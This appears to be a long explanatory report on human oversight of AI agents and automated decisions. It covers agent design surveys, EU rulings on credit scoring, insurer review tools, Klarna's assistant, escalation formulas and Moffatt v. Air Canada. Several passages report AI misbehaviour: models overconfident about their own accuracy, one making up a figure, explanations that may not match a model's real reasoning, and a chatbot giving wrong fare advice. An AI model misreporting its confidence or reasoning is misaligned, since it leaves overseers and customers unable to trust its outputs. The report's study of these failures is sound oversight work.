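For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked engineers how they had built agents that real users rely on. The researchers, mostly at universities, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results cover 86 surveyed systems that were in regular use or in a pilot.

Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 had fixed the order of their agent's main tasks in advance. For example, one agent helps medical staff obtain an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It has some freedom within each task but cannot change the order.

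The teams limited the damage their agents could do in several other ways. One agent investigates faults in a company's live systems, but it can't change those systems, so it writes a report for an engineer. Others make changes in a sealed-off copy, where automated checks run before anything reaches the real system. Another has only the access rights of the person using it. Only one team let its agent explore freely, and it did so inside a sealed-off copy with strict checks.

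Many organisations also started with their own staff, who were the main users of 52% of the surveyed systems. Engineers explained that mistakes do less harm there and an expert is close by. Good results inside the organisation may therefore not carry over to customers, who can't tell as easily when an answer is wrong.

The teams set these limits mainly because they worried about reliability. They put correct results ahead of security, and often relied on measures such as read-only access to provide both. That is a weak basis for security, because an agent that can only read may still expose what it reads, and 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data.

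Pan and colleagues recruited some participants through their own professional networks, and most of the teams they interviewed were in the Americas. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Models have also improved considerably since 2025, so ten steps may no longer be typical.

### Which actions organisations leave to agents

Despite their different methods, the studies broadly agree on which work organisations hand over to agents. Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama describe it as structured work with results people can check and mistakes that are limited or reversible. Software fits this description well because programmers can test new code and restore the old version. This helps explain software's large share of the usage data.

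| Kind of action | Examples | Common arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and searching | Looking up insurance coverage, scanning code for flaws | The agent works alone |
| Drafting and recommending | A reply to a customer, a fault report | The agent prepares it, and a person decides whether to use it |
| Making changes that people can test and undo | Editing code in a sealed-off copy | The agent works alone, and a check follows before release |
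| Making changes that nobody can undo | Paying money, deleting data | The agent waits for approval |

The agreement is weaker evidence because the sources are not fully independent. Anthropic was one of the OECD's 25 organisations, and ten of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed named models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

The last row also has exceptions. The most autonomous groups of actions in Anthropic's sample included sending meeting reminders and trading cryptocurrency for profit. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

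The studies differ more on when a person should step in. The OECD's interviewees and the teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* mostly have a person step in at a fixed point before an important action. Experienced Claude Code users more often let the agent continue and interrupt it if they see a problem. That can work for a programmer who can test the code before release, but it offers little protection against a wrong payment, because the money may have gone before anyone notices.

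People can undo a reversible action only once they notice it was wrong. When code fails a test, developers learn of the problem within minutes. Pan and colleagues found that feedback on the agent that prepares requests for insurance approval came only later, through financial losses or delays in approving a patient's treatment.

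## Credit scores and insurance claims: when a recommendation is the decision

An advisory tool's recommendation can in effect be the decision if the people who use the tool nearly always follow it. The EU's highest court has ruled on when this is true of credit scores, and patients in the United States have sued health insurers over a similar question.

### SCHUFA and the refused loan

A lender in Germany refused a loan to a woman, named in the court papers only as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA uses the past behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict how likely someone is to repay a loan, and passes the resulting score to its business partners.

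OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and asked it to erase entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose which factors it had used and how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only supplied information and that its partners made the decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. That court answered in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling.

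The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court treats this as a general ban that applies whether or not anyone invokes it. An organisation may still take such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

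SCHUFA argued that its partners took the decisions. The Court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically. To assess the effect on the person, the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

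The Court also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank might have to, but it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculated the score, so the applicant couldn't get an explanation from either.

The ruling did not make credit scoring illegal. The Court left it to the Wiesbaden judges to examine whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring. Those judges doubted that it did, because the German rules covered the use of scores but not their production. The Court also did not say what percentage of refusals amounts to drawing strongly on a score.

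### Applying the test

A manager can apply the ruling to a tool by answering three questions:

1. Does the software evaluate a particular person from their data, for example with a score, a rank or a risk label?
2. Does something important to that person depend on the result, such as a loan, a job or a contract?
3. When the result is unfavourable, how often does the person get a favourable outcome anyway?

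If the answers are yes, yes and hardly ever, the manager should treat the software's result as the decision. The organisation then needs to establish which exception in Article 22 covers the decision and prepare to explain it.

Suppose a furniture shop offers payment by instalments and buys credit scores from an agency. The manager looks up the last 400 applicants who scored below the agency's suggested limit and finds that staff accepted three. The shop refused more than 99% of them, which is "almost all" by any reading. If staff had accepted 120, the score would look more like one factor among several. A shop whose acceptances fall between these two numbers needs legal advice.

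The count should cover only low scores, since those were the cases that mattered in the ruling. A shop that turns away many high scorers for its own reasons might look independent overall even if it never accepts a low scorer.

The SCHUFA ruling concerned a score from an outside agency. If the shop calculated the score itself, the decision could not be attributed to another company, and the question would be whether the shop's staff had really taken part in it.

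### What a person can ask to know

If a result counts as an automated decision, the person it affects can ask how the organisation reached it. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Her case led to a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

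Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had been unfavourable. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company owed her more information. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, considered that the company had already given her enough, even though it had provided nothing further since the ruling.

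The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, so a general description of how the company scores people is not enough. If Dun & Bradstreet sent CK one result and the operator acted on another, the company has to explain how it reached the one that counted against her.

To satisfy this right, the company has to explain to CK, concisely and intelligibly, which of her data it used and how. It cannot excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be concise and intelligible enough. An expert appointed in Vienna had wanted CK to receive the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation. The Court put more weight on whether she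 could understand it. The explanation is meant to let her contest the decision, which she can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it.

The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the person how far the result would have changed if the data had been different.

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access where it would reveal a trade secret, but the Court ruled that no country may decide the matter in advance this way.

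### What this asks of staff

Staff at the furniture shop will eventually have to tell an applicant why the shop refused them. "Our partner's model combines 60 characteristics" is true but doesn't help the applicant. A useful answer might be: "Your score was based on your payment record, your past addresses and the age of your bank account. An unpaid bill of 140 euros lowered it most. Without that bill, your score would have been above our limit."

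The employee can write the last sentence only if somebody has rerun the calculation without the unpaid bill. This requires a record of the data and model version used for the original score, and a supplier willing to rerun it. The shop should put both requirements in the contract before it refuses its first customer, because the supplier will have less reason to agree afterwards. The sentence must also include every change the applicant would have needed to make. If they would have needed to pay the bill and stay longer at one address, mentioning only the bill would mislead them.

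After hearing the explanation, the applicant may reply that the bill belongs to somebody else with the same name. The employee then needs a way to get the record corrected and somebody with the power to reconsider the application. Without both, the right to contest the decision is of little use.

These duties are harder to meet with a language model, because the explanation it gives for ranking an applicant low may not match how it produced the ranking. An organisation with no better evidence will struggle to explain the procedure it "actually applied".

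### The UK's test and a proposed change to Article 22

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with rules that have applied since February 2026. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful has to consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling (automated evaluation of a person from their data). UK courts may take the SCHUFA ruling into account, but it does not bind them.

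The Act also loosened the ban, so organisations may now let software alone make most significant decisions if they tell the person affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. An organisation that wrongly believes its staff are involved in a decision may fail to offer these safeguards.

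The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its guidance on AI and data protection that reviewers should take an active part, consider all the available information, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation. This guidance predates the Act, so organisations should check for newer guidance written for the Act.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22. The new wording would make clear that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead. The proposal has no effect until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it, so a manager who wants to rely on the contract exception should check the text in force. The EU AI Act has separate rules on human oversight.

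### Cigna's PxDx system

In American health insurance, the person who formally makes a decision can contribute little to it. Many US states bar insurers from rejecting a claim on medical grounds until a company doctor has reviewed it, and that doctor's name appears on the rejection letter.

In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published an investigation of how the insurer Cigna handled some of these reviews. Cigna's system, PxDx, is much simpler than a language model. Cigna has a list of the tests and treatments it accepts for particular illnesses, and software flags claims that don't match. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

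Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of the year. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

One of the denied claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, who is a doctor, appealed. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, although his own doctor had found a deficiency through this test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read his records and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid.

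Few patients appeal. A Cigna document estimated that only 5% would do so after a PxDx denial. Before PxDx, Cigna had paid many small claims without question because a proper review cost more than the bill. When it considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to elaborate and did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Cigna also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so they determine who pays and do not stop anyone from receiving care. The former executive who developed PxDx defended it as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna was entitled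 to deny.

Cigna members have since sued the company in federal court in California. According to The Hospitalist, they argue that it broke a state rule requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Minute Order* (2026) gave them until 15 October to ask for class certification, which would let them sue on behalf of other members in the same position. Written arguments on that request run until late February 2027, so a ruling on whether PxDx reviews were lawful is still some way off.

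### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The case against UnitedHealth, another large insurer, is less clear because the company describes a review process in which doctors do much more than sign off. The case concerns Medicare Advantage, under which private insurers provide public health cover for older Americans. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth manages these patients' care after they leave hospital and uses a tool called nH Predict to help plan it.

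Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, sets out the plaintiffs' side in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*. The tool at issue, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient should need. Gene Lokken, aged 91, had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors to end cover. They also allege that patients won about 90% of appeals against such denials, but that only about 0.2% appealed.

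UnitedHealth denies this. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, deal with patients and facilities, and can approve care but not deny it. If they can't tell whether care is medically necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who reviews the patient's clinical information individually. The company calls nH Predict a care support tool. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services business, told Becker's that coverage decisions follow official criteria and the terms of the member's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

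Both accounts could be partly right. Potter cites internal documents, reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the predicted days. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. A coordinator under that target cannot deny care but influences when a case reaches a doctor. If the evidence shows that coordinators referred cases once the predicted days ran out, then the prediction determined who got a review that could end their cover, even if a doctor read every file.

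The plaintiffs are now due to receive much of that evidence. The surviving claims are mainly about contract, because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), dated 9 March, requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works and whether its makers designed it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also disclose how it trained staff, how it rewarded and disciplined coordinators, and what its internal AI Review Board did. It does not have to hand over the source code or underlying data. The judge did not decide whether UnitedHealth used the tool to make coverage decisions.

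UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, and noted that the court had not certified a class. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December to request certification and set the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have changed, because the court's *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September records that the judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

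### Signs that a review is real

A signature or a job description cannot show that somebody considered a case. The evidence that the two lawsuits depend on suggests what an overseer can look for instead.

The quickest check is time per case. An overseer can divide the hours reviewers worked by the number of cases they closed, then time a careful colleague reading a few files. If the colleague needs four minutes and the average is 1.2 seconds, that is enough to show that reviewers aren't reading most of the files. An average can hide a mixture of careful and careless work, so it helps to look separately at the fastest cases and at any that reviewers approved in batches. A long time is weaker evidence, because a file can stay open while the reviewer does something else.

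A reviewer also needs the underlying file. Someone who sees only "mismatch" or "score 412" has nothing to check it against. A bank clerk who cannot find out what went into a SCHUFA score can still compare it with the applicant's payslips and bank statements. The system should log whether the reviewer opened the patient's records or the applicant's documents before signing.

Reviewers also need the authority to depart from the output, which depends on more than the formal rules. A coordinator who may approve extra days of care, but risks discipline for exceeding the prediction, in practice lacks that authority. The overseer should read reviewers' targets and bonus rules, and ask what happened to the last person who disagreed with the system. If disagreeing takes longer than agreeing, a scorecard that counts only closed cases rewards reviewers for agreeing.

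Finally, reviewers should record each time they depart from the software's recommendation. The record should include what the software recommended, what the reviewer decided and why, and whether a manager later reversed that decision. The organisation can then see whether departures come from all its reviewers or only one, and whether they tend to involve the same kind of case. For example, if several reviewers keep overriding the software for patients who live alone, it is probably missing something about those patients.

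### Why a low override rate proves little

The override rate is the share of outputs that reviewers change. A low rate does not by itself show that the system is accurate, as suppliers may claim, or that reviewers approve its outputs without checking them, as critics may claim.

If reviewers never change a correct output, the override rate equals the system's error rate multiplied by the reviewers' catch rate. Very different pairs of numbers can give the same result, as in these two invented systems:

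| | Accurate system, attentive reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs the reviewer changes | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 9% |
| Wrong outputs that go through | 1 | 91 |

A high override rate can mislead too, because reviewers may be changing outputs that were right.

To tell the two systems apart, an organisation needs to know how many of the accepted outputs were wrong. Appeals are a poor guide to this because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. If the plaintiffs' figures for nH Predict are right, patients appealed 200 of every 100,000 denials and won 180 of those appeals. The other 99,800 denials could be mostly right or mostly wrong. High success rates on appeal aren't unique to nH Predict. According to Potter, Medicare Advantage patients appealed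 about 12% of all denials in 2023, and more than 80% of the appeals succeeded.

A better method is for the organisation to take a random sample of 100 outputs that reviewers accepted and have experienced colleagues decide each case from the files, without seeing the software's recommendation. They should find about nine errors with the poor system in the table, and probably none with the accurate one. Some disagreements will be matters of judgement, so a third person should settle them before anyone counts them as errors.

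As a rule of thumb, if a random sample contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the sample size. For 100 files that is 3%, or up to 9,000 wrong denials out of 300,000. An insurer would need an error-free sample of 3,000 files to lower that limit to 0.1%.

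## Customer service: how requests are routed and when a person takes over

At Cigna, a doctor at least had to sign each denial, but in customer service an AI agent can close most requests without any employee seeing them. The amount of human oversight therefore depends on which requests the system passes to employees. The assistant at Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers buy now and pay later, is a well-documented example.

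### Klarna's assistant from 2024 to 2026

Klarna launched its customer service assistant in early 2024, using OpenAI's models. OpenAI's customer story, *Klarna*, reports that in its first month the assistant held 2.3 million conversations, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time staff. It also reports that customers resolved their problems in under two minutes instead of 11, repeat enquiries fell by 25%, and satisfaction matched that for human staff.

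These figures don't measure how often the assistant is wrong, since a customer who gets a wrong answer in two minutes may be satisfied with it and never ask again. The volume figures also need care. A year later, *How Klarna's AI assistant redefined customer support at scale* (2025), by LangChain, whose software Klarna used, reported 2.5 million conversations "to date", barely more than the first month's total.

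In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had put too much weight on cost and that this had led to "lower quality". According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), he wanted customers always to be able to speak to a person. Klarna began a pilot with two new service staff and hoped the pilot would eventually lead to a replacement for the few thousand workers it used through outside firms. The reversal was smaller than it sounded, since a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Klarna was "very much still AI-first".

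By November 2025, Klarna's assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff and had saved $60 million, according to company figures reported by the trade news site Customer Experience Dive. Quarterly spending on customer service and operations had risen from $42 million to $50 million in a year, but the number of active users had grown by 32%, so spending per user fell by about 10%, which is consistent with the claimed savings. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, said customers had complained that the assistant gave generic answers and couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna said customers were still as satisfied with the assistant as with human staff, which could be true despite the complaints if the assistant mostly gets easy questions.

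Siemiatkowski described the division of labour in a podcast interview, reported in February by Mitchell (2026) in *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*. The assistant answers easy questions, while human help becomes a "VIP experience", partly provided by Klarna customers who work for it part-time. Customer Experience Dive has a fuller account. In November 2026, Klarna also opened a separate assistant to a small group of users. It helps them shop, make bookings and manage returns, according to EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026). According to the headline of Klarna's own announcement, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), it can also buy the product.

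### One request from start to finish

Klarna has disclosed little about how it built its customer service assistant, as the investment firm Sequoia Capital notes in *Better Agents Need Better Documentation*. But published descriptions and an outside test are enough to follow a typical request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund because an 80-euro lamp she bought through Klarna arrived broken.

The software has to identify the type of each request. LangChain describes an assistant that routes requests and adjusts the model's instructions to the situation. If the software mistakes a complaint about a broken lamp for one about a late delivery, the model may look up the wrong policy and apply it correctly.

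The assistant finds the policy through retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the text the model reads. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that Klarna mainly had to make sure its manuals were clear enough. Even with clear manuals, though, the system can retrieve the wrong page. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper on another customer service agent, measured how often the system's top choice among standard answers was correct. The figure was about 57% for a search program alone and about 81% when a language model read the candidates and supporting evidence before choosing.

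The assistant also needs the facts of the order. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Klarna’s AI chatbot* (2024) describes a test in February 2024 in which a reviewer bought something with Klarna and questioned the assistant about it. Its answers included the price, the shop and the date of purchase. In 15 minutes of probing, the reviewer could not get it to make anything up.

Klarna's assistant then either handles the request itself or passes it to an employee. The retail magazine Chain Store Age listed refunds, returns, cancellations and disputes among the assistant's tasks at launch, but The Pragmatic Engineer found that it passed anything beyond basic information to a person. If Klarna let the assistant approve refunds of up to 100 euros, it could refund the lamp itself but would have to pass a refund request for a 900-euro sofa to an employee.

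The employee may have to pass the case on again. According to Klarna's *Annual report* for 2025, first-line staff handle simple complaints and specialist teams take the complex or serious ones. Klarna aims to assess and acknowledge high-priority complaints within an hour and resolve them within 72 hours.

### Fixed rules and requests for a person

The simplest triggers for handing a request to a person are fixed rules, such as "every refund over 100 euros" or "anything about a death". Staff can read them, test them and explain them to a customer. Rules about amounts are the most dependable, because the software can compare two numbers without interpreting what anyone wrote.

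Rules that escalate certain topics depend on the system classifying each request correctly. Someone who has taken over another person's account may ask only to change the delivery address, and a rule that escalates "fraud" won't catch that request. Klarna's assistant had a list of topics to avoid, and when the tester tried to chat about something other than shopping, it quickly handed the conversation to a person. Even so, The Pragmatic Engineer reports that another user got it to write computer code.

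Vulnerable customers are harder to identify with rules. Klarna looks for illness, bereavement, the end of a relationship, little ability to absorb a financial shock, and low confidence with money. It trains staff to recognise these signs and lets them write off a debt when the customer's situation warrants it. But staff can recognise the signs only in conversations they see. The software has something to detect when a customer writes "my husband died and I can't pay", but a customer who keeps asking when the payment is due may just seem forgetful.

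One remedy is to track the whole conversation instead of reacting to single words. The software in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* keeps running counts during the conversation. Signals from the routing stage can propose an escalation, but fixed rules applied to those counts decide whether it happens. A company could set a rule that escalates the conversation at the third repetition of a question, regardless of the model's assessment.

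Routing rules also reflect what the company values. An engineer who worked at Citibank around 2008 told The Pragmatic Engineer that the bank automated its phone support, found that this annoyed customers, and then connected its most valuable customers directly to a person. Those customers were not necessarily the ones who most needed help.

Customers can also trigger an escalation by asking for a person. Klarna lets them do this in the chat if the assistant can't resolve the problem, or request a callback through its website. This catches failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but it misses customers who give up and those who have no reason to ask because they believe a wrong answer.

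### When a review is worth its cost

Sending a request to a person costs staff time, and it helps only if the agent was wrong and the person notices. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the agent's action is wrong, d the reviewer's catch rate, L the loss from a wrong action, and c the cost of one review.

Suppose a wrong refund costs 200 euros, a review costs 3 euros, and reviewers catch 80% of errors. Review then saves money if more than about 1.9% of refunds are wrong, because 3 ÷ (0.8 × 200) is about 0.019. If reviewers catch only 20% of errors, review saves money only if more than 7.5% of refunds are wrong.

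The share of errors that reviewers catch can determine whether human review saves more than it costs. If the agent gets 4% of refunds wrong, 1,000 refunds contain 40 errors. If reviewing them costs 3,000 euros, careful reviewers would save 6,400 euros by catching 32 errors, while inattentive reviewers would catch eight and save only 1,600. A company that has never measured its reviewers' catch rate can't know whether its reviews are worth the cost.

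The formula assumes that reviewers never change a correct action. If they wrongly change 1% of correct refunds, at 200 euros each, the threshold for careful reviewers rises from 1.9% to about 3.1%.

The loss should include what the customer loses. Wrongly refusing a refund saves the company money at first, so a calculation based only on the company's accounts would send wrongly granted refunds to a reviewer but not wrongly refused ones. The formula also doesn't replace legal duties. Where Article 22 of the GDPR gives someone the right to human intervention, the company has to provide it even if it costs more than it saves.

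The underlying idea predates language models. In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow published a rule for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. Under Chow's reject rule, the machine should decline to classify an item when its best guess is too likely to be wrong, and the cut-off depends on how much worse an error is than a rejection. More recently, researchers working on "learning to defer" have trained models to choose which cases to hand to a human expert. That choice should account for the expert's errors as well as the machine's, which is why the formula includes d.

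### Confidence that does not match accuracy

Nobody knows p for a single request, so many systems use the model's own confidence instead. Under the rule in *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026), the agent should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of escalating to the cost of an error. This is the review formula for a reviewer who catches every error. If a review costs 3 euros and an error costs 200, the agent should act alone only if it is at least 98.5% likely to be right.

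The researchers tested eight language models on records of real outcomes and human decisions, such as whether a guest kept a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, and whether readers considered a comment toxic. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers told the model how accurate a simple statistical rule was for similar cases, and worked out the stated accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

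That point varied widely, even between models from one company. It was about 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. On the fitted trend, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B would still escalate more than half of its cases even at 100% accuracy. A company that switches to a new model may therefore see escalations double or fall sharply even though nobody has changed the rules.

The researchers then withheld the accuracy figure and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. The model was overconfident in 66% of 304 comparisons. Averages hid some of the errors. For example, GPT-5-mini's inferred estimate was 80% overall, close to the true 78%, but it was 38 percentage points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 too high for one group of comments.

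Overconfidence matters most near the threshold. Suppose a refund agent is 99% confident about each of 1,000 refunds but is right about only 95% of them. With the careful reviewers from before, the company should review any refund with more than a 1.9% chance of error. The agent's confidence implies a 1% chance, so all 1,000 go through without review, including 50 wrong ones. Reviewing all 1,000 would have cost 3,000 euros and saved 8,000.

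Telling a model to be careful does not reliably improve its decisions about when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told models that a wrong answer cost four times as much as escalating, which means they should act only if they are at least 75% likely to be right. With no other change, a small model from Alibaba's Qwen family made the right choice 64% of the time, up from 62%. GPT-5-mini improved from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also had more room to reason. Training the Qwen model to calculate the expected cost raised its score to almost 100%, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Models can learn the rule easily enough, but someone still has to give them a sound estimate of how likely they are to be right.

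The tests covered only yes-or-no predictions, and newer models' stated confidence may be more accurate. A company can check its own agent by grouping past requests according to the agent's stated confidence and counting how many it got right in each group. It should do this separately for refunds, address changes and other kinds of request, so that overconfidence on one kind doesn't cancel out underconfidence on another.

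Engineers can then correct the scores. *LoMASA* (2026) describes an assistant that helps prepare quotes for business customers. It uses the probabilities its model assigns to the possible answers, because the confidence stated in the model's answers tends to be too high. The assistant adjusts these probabilities to match the model's accuracy and applies thresholds chosen for a target error rate. Doubtful cases go to a slower model and, if necessary, to a person.

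### More escalations, less time for each

The formula treats each review separately, but reviewers share a limited number of hours. If a company receives 10,000 requests a day and escalates 6% of them, the 600 reviews take 40 staff hours at four minutes each, which fills five eight-hour shifts.

After a bad week, a manager lowers the threshold so that the system escalates 15% of requests, or 1,500 reviews. Without more staff, each review gets 1.6 minutes. Keeping the original four minutes would take 100 staff hours.

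The larger queue contains more errors, but the company may catch fewer of them. Suppose 5% of the original 600 actions were wrong and reviewers caught 80% of those errors, or 24 of 30. The 900 additional cases are less risky, and if 2% of them are wrong, the total rises to 48 errors. If the rush cuts the catch rate to 20%, reviewers stop about ten. They would need to catch at least half to stop as many as before. The manager would see two and a half times as many reviews and could easily mistake that for better oversight.

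Daily totals also don't show peaks. If half of the 600 escalations arrive within two hours, they need 20 hours of work, but five people can provide only ten in that time. Some customers then have to wait, or the reviewers have to rush.

When staff time is short, the company should first do the reviews that prevent the largest expected loss per minute. A one-minute check of a 500-euro refund to a new bank account may be worth more than ten minutes on a disputed delivery fee. The company should also decide in advance what happens when the queue is full. The agent could hold the action until someone is free, which is slow but safe for a payment. If the software lets the action proceed after a delay, actions will go through without approval on the busiest days.

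### Checking requests that no trigger caught

Rules, confidence scores and customers' requests all miss errors that look ordinary. Random sampling can find them because it selects cases regardless of how they look. It also provides the estimate of p used in the formula.

In the company above, 9,400 requests a day never reach a person. Checking a random 1% of them means 94 reviews, or about six hours of work at four minutes each. If 0.5% of the 9,400 are wrong, there are 47 errors a day, and the sample will contain about one every two days. Sampling is therefore almost useless for stopping individual mistakes, but over a month it should find around 14 errors, which may be enough to show whether most involve the same kind of return.

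A small sample can miss a rare but expensive error, so the company may want to sample large refunds more heavily and correct for this when it calculates the overall rate. If the reviewers who check the sample also clear the escalation queue, they will be tempted to skip the sample in a busy week. If they do, the company loses its estimate of p just when the agent's work may have changed.

### What gets lost in a handover

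An escalation can fail even when it reaches the right person, because that person lacks the context. Suppose the lamp's buyer has described the damage, sent a photograph and been told she can keep the lamp. If the employee sees only "customer wants refund, 80 euros", the buyer has to start again, and the employee may demand that she return the lamp.

A summary written by the agent can do more harm than no summary. If the agent misread the case, its summary will probably contain the same misreading, and an employee who relies on it will approve the mistake. Long conversations add to the risk. The system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* limits how many turns and characters of the conversation it passes to the model, so the buyer's first message, which describes the damage, could be dropped before the agent writes a summary.

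When an employee takes over a case, they need the customer's own words and attachments, the policy passage the agent used, any promises the agent made, and a record of its tool calls. The record shows whether the agent has already paid a refund, so that the employee doesn't pay it again. The employee should also see the reason for the handover. If it is "over 100 euros", they need to check the amount, while "customer asked for a person" may mean that the agent misunderstood the problem.

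Klarna surveys customers after they use first-line support, asking whether it solved their problem and how satisfied they were. Comparing survey responses for chats that were handed to a person with responses for those that weren't would show whether handovers frustrate customers, but not whether support gave them correct answers.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on who is responsible for a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), which arose from a wrong answer that had satisfied the customer. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, decided the case.

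On 11 November 2022, the day his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, reduced prices for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But it linked to a page that said the airline would not consider requests made after travel. Moffatt bought tickets from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for the refund within the week.

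A fixed rule that escalated any question about a death could have sent this one to a person. The other triggers would probably have missed it, because the question was routine and Moffatt had no reason to doubt the answer. Moffatt also spoke by telephone that day to an employee, who said that each flight would cost about 380 Canadian dollars at the reduced rate. There is no evidence that they discussed claiming the rate afterwards, so the call did not correct the chatbot's answer.

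Moffatt then exchanged emails with the airline for months, and in February 2023 sent it a screenshot of the chat. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline still did not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada also pointed out that the correct information was on another page, but did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than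 another.

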